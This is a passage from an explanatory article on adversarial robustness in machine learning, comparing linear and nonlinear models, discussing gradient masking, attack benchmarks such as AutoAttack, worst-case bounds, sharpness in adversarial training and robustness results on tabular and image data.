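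Some theory also began with linear models. Feng and Paudice recount that researchers first worked out which direction the weights approach during adversarial training of logistic regression, then extended the analysis to linear networks, which stack several linear layers. The simple examples in which accuracy conflicts with robustness, or robustness needs extra data, were also starting points for theory.

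### Flat regions and misleading gradients

In a linear model, changing a feature by a given amount changes the score by the same amount at every input. If the score is flat around one input, all the weights are zero and the model makes the same prediction for every input. A neural network's score can be flat around each data point while its prediction still changes between them.

A nonlinear step can make a model much more robust, as the earlier classifier with 784 pixels shows. Each weight was +0.1 or −0.1, and changing every pixel by 0.05 lowered the margin from 3 to −0.92. Suppose every pixel of an unaltered image is exactly 0 or 1, and the model rounds each pixel to the nearer of these values before applying the weights. The attack then has no effect, nor does any other attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.5, and accuracy on unaltered images stays the same. A network can learn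 steps of this kind, but a linear model cannot, whatever its weights.

Rounding also makes gradient attacks overstate robustness. The rounded model's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the sign method changes nothing at any budget. But with a budget of 0.6, an attacker can flip any pixel. Each flip in the right direction lowers the margin by 0.1, so 31 of them are enough to overturn a margin of 3. The model is robust only to budgets below 0.5, yet a gradient attack has a success rate of zero above that threshold too. An attacker who ignores the rounding and uses the linear model's weights would find the right pixels immediately.

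Published defences have failed in large numbers under better attacks. Balda and colleagues report that attacks from 2018 got past seven of nine defences at a single conference, all of which had claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. (The nine didn't include defences with a mathematical guarantee.)

Testers now look for signs that an attack is weaker than the best possible one. One sign is that the attack succeeds less often when its budget grows. This can't happen with the best attack, because a larger budget permits everything that a smaller one does. He et al. saw it when they attacked FT-Transformer, a network for tabular data, on breast-cancer records, and they suggest that misleading gradients may be the cause. Another sign is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one, since a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. *Auto-ART* (2026),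 a framework for automated robustness testing, screens models for unreliable gradients and for discrepancies between the two kinds of attack.

Many researchers also use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety. Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent. A third is Croce and Hein's boundary attack, whose basic step is the exact solution for a linear model with limited feature ranges. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so a flat region can't make it fail in the same way.

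### No formula for the worst case

Even a network built from simple units has no closed formula for its worst case. Many networks use units that output zero for a negative input (off) and pass a positive input through unchanged (on). The network is linear across inputs that turn on the same units, so the best attack among those inputs is easy to find. But 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, on–off patterns, and a small change to the network's input may switch many units.

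The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes three ways to find or bound a network's worst-case loss. Gradient search finds a harmful change to the input, and the resulting loss is a lower bound on the worst case. Exact combinatorial methods find the true worst case, but the number of activation patterns limits the networks they can handle. Convex relaxations replace the network with a simpler problem whose worst-case loss is at least as high, which gives an upper bound.

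*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives an upper bound on the robust error of a network that classifies MNIST digits. No ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 can raise the network's test error above 5.8%. The true robust error may be lower, and running an attack gives only a lower bound on it. For a two-class linear model with unrestricted features, the two bounds are equal.

The simple formula can also fail to apply when the classifier is linear. For example, researchers use logistic regression to classify the internal activations of language models, but an attacker who edits the text changes those activations only indirectly.

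### Sharpness during training

Linear theory also leaves out part of how networks behave during training. Feng and Paudice tracked sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable when sharpness exceeds 2/η. In a quadratic valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by |1 − ηλ|, which exceeds 1 when λ is greater than 2/η.

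When networks are trained ordinarily, sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. Feng and Paudice found that in adversarial training it rises and then drifts downwards while oscillating. They saw this in four types of network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. When they made small random changes to the training data instead of adversarial ones, sharpness followed the ordinary pattern, so the difference isn't explained by the data constantly changing.

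Ordinary linear regression can't show either pattern because, with squared loss, its curvature depends only on the features, so sharpness stays the same throughout training. To study the effect mathematically, Feng and Paudice needed a model that multiplies two learned parameters, with prediction v(a + z) for input z. They trained it on one example whose input and target are both zero. Under certain starting conditions, ordinary training ends with a sharpness close to 2/η, where η is the step size, or nearly 200 when η is 0.01. Adversarial training ends with a sharpness that approaches zero as the step size and the attacker's budget approach zero.

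The network experiments used all the training data at every step, whereas practitioners usually train on small random batches. Sharpness measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights, so a lower value doesn't by itself mean the network resists changes to its inputs.

### Linear and non-linear models on the same data

To compare the robustness of different models, researchers must give the attacker the same budget against each one. In a comparison by He and colleagues, which used the same values of ε on the same scaled features for every model, logistic regression was the most vulnerable on numerical data. On census records, which also contain categories, attackers needed larger budgets to succeed as often against two transformer networks as against logistic regression or a simpler network.

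Even with equal budgets, some of the networks' apparent advantage may come from weaker attacks, because the sign method is only approximate on a network. The success rate reported by He and colleagues also counts inputs that a model gets wrong without any attack. On a housing dataset, logistic regression started with an error rate of 30%, while the simpler network started with 14%.

*A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) sets the budget differently and gets a more favourable result for logistic regression. For each record, the attacker must stay within a region defined by either the three most similar training cases or the single most similar one. The table shows average accuracy over 27 tabular datasets. XGBoost and LightGBM combine many decision trees, while Howso, the paper's main system, predicts from stored examples.

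| Model | No attack | Region from three cases | Region from one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 79.5% | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| XGBoost | 83.4% | 63.3% | 69.1% |
| LightGBM | 83.5% | 61.9% | 71.7% |
| Howso | 81.9% | 59.6% | 73.7% |
| Single decision tree | 78.3% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.6% | 43.6% | 75.7% |

Logistic regression was the most accurate model in the wider region, although three other models were clearly more accurate without an attack. A decision tree's prediction is flat except where a feature crosses one of its thresholds. This flatness alone gives little protection, because a tiny change can alter the prediction if a threshold lies close to a record. These results show that a more flexible model isn't automatically more robust. They don't contradict TabAttackBench, which tested neural networks but no trees.

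Kernel machines are an intermediate case because they are linear in features computed from the inputs but not in the inputs themselves. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* compared two kernel machines with a fully connected network, using the CaFA attack, which tries to keep altered records valid. The kernel machines were more robust on phishing and bank-marketing data, but the network was clearly more robust on census data. The accuracies cover only the records that met the attack's validity rules, and these records may differ between models.

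Niewzwaag and colleagues attacked logistic regression and two neural networks on loan data, changing only the features that an applicant can alter. Adversarial training greatly improved robustness to the attack used in training. The benefit carried over well to other gradient-based attacks, but only weakly to salt-and-pepper noise, which corrupts features without using gradients. Testing a model only against the attack it was trained on can therefore make it look safer than it is. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection and preserved performance on unaltered loans.

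*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed image classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the most robust of 98 models classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The 98 models averaged 87.5% and 53.4%. The best ordinary model classified 99.5% of unaltered images correctly, about six percentage points more than the most robust model.

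The listed models date from 2018 to 2024 and were tested with a perturbation budget about an eighth of the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten digits. A stronger attack than AutoAttack could still lower the 75.28%, whereas the robust accuracy of a two-class linear model at the same budget would be exact.
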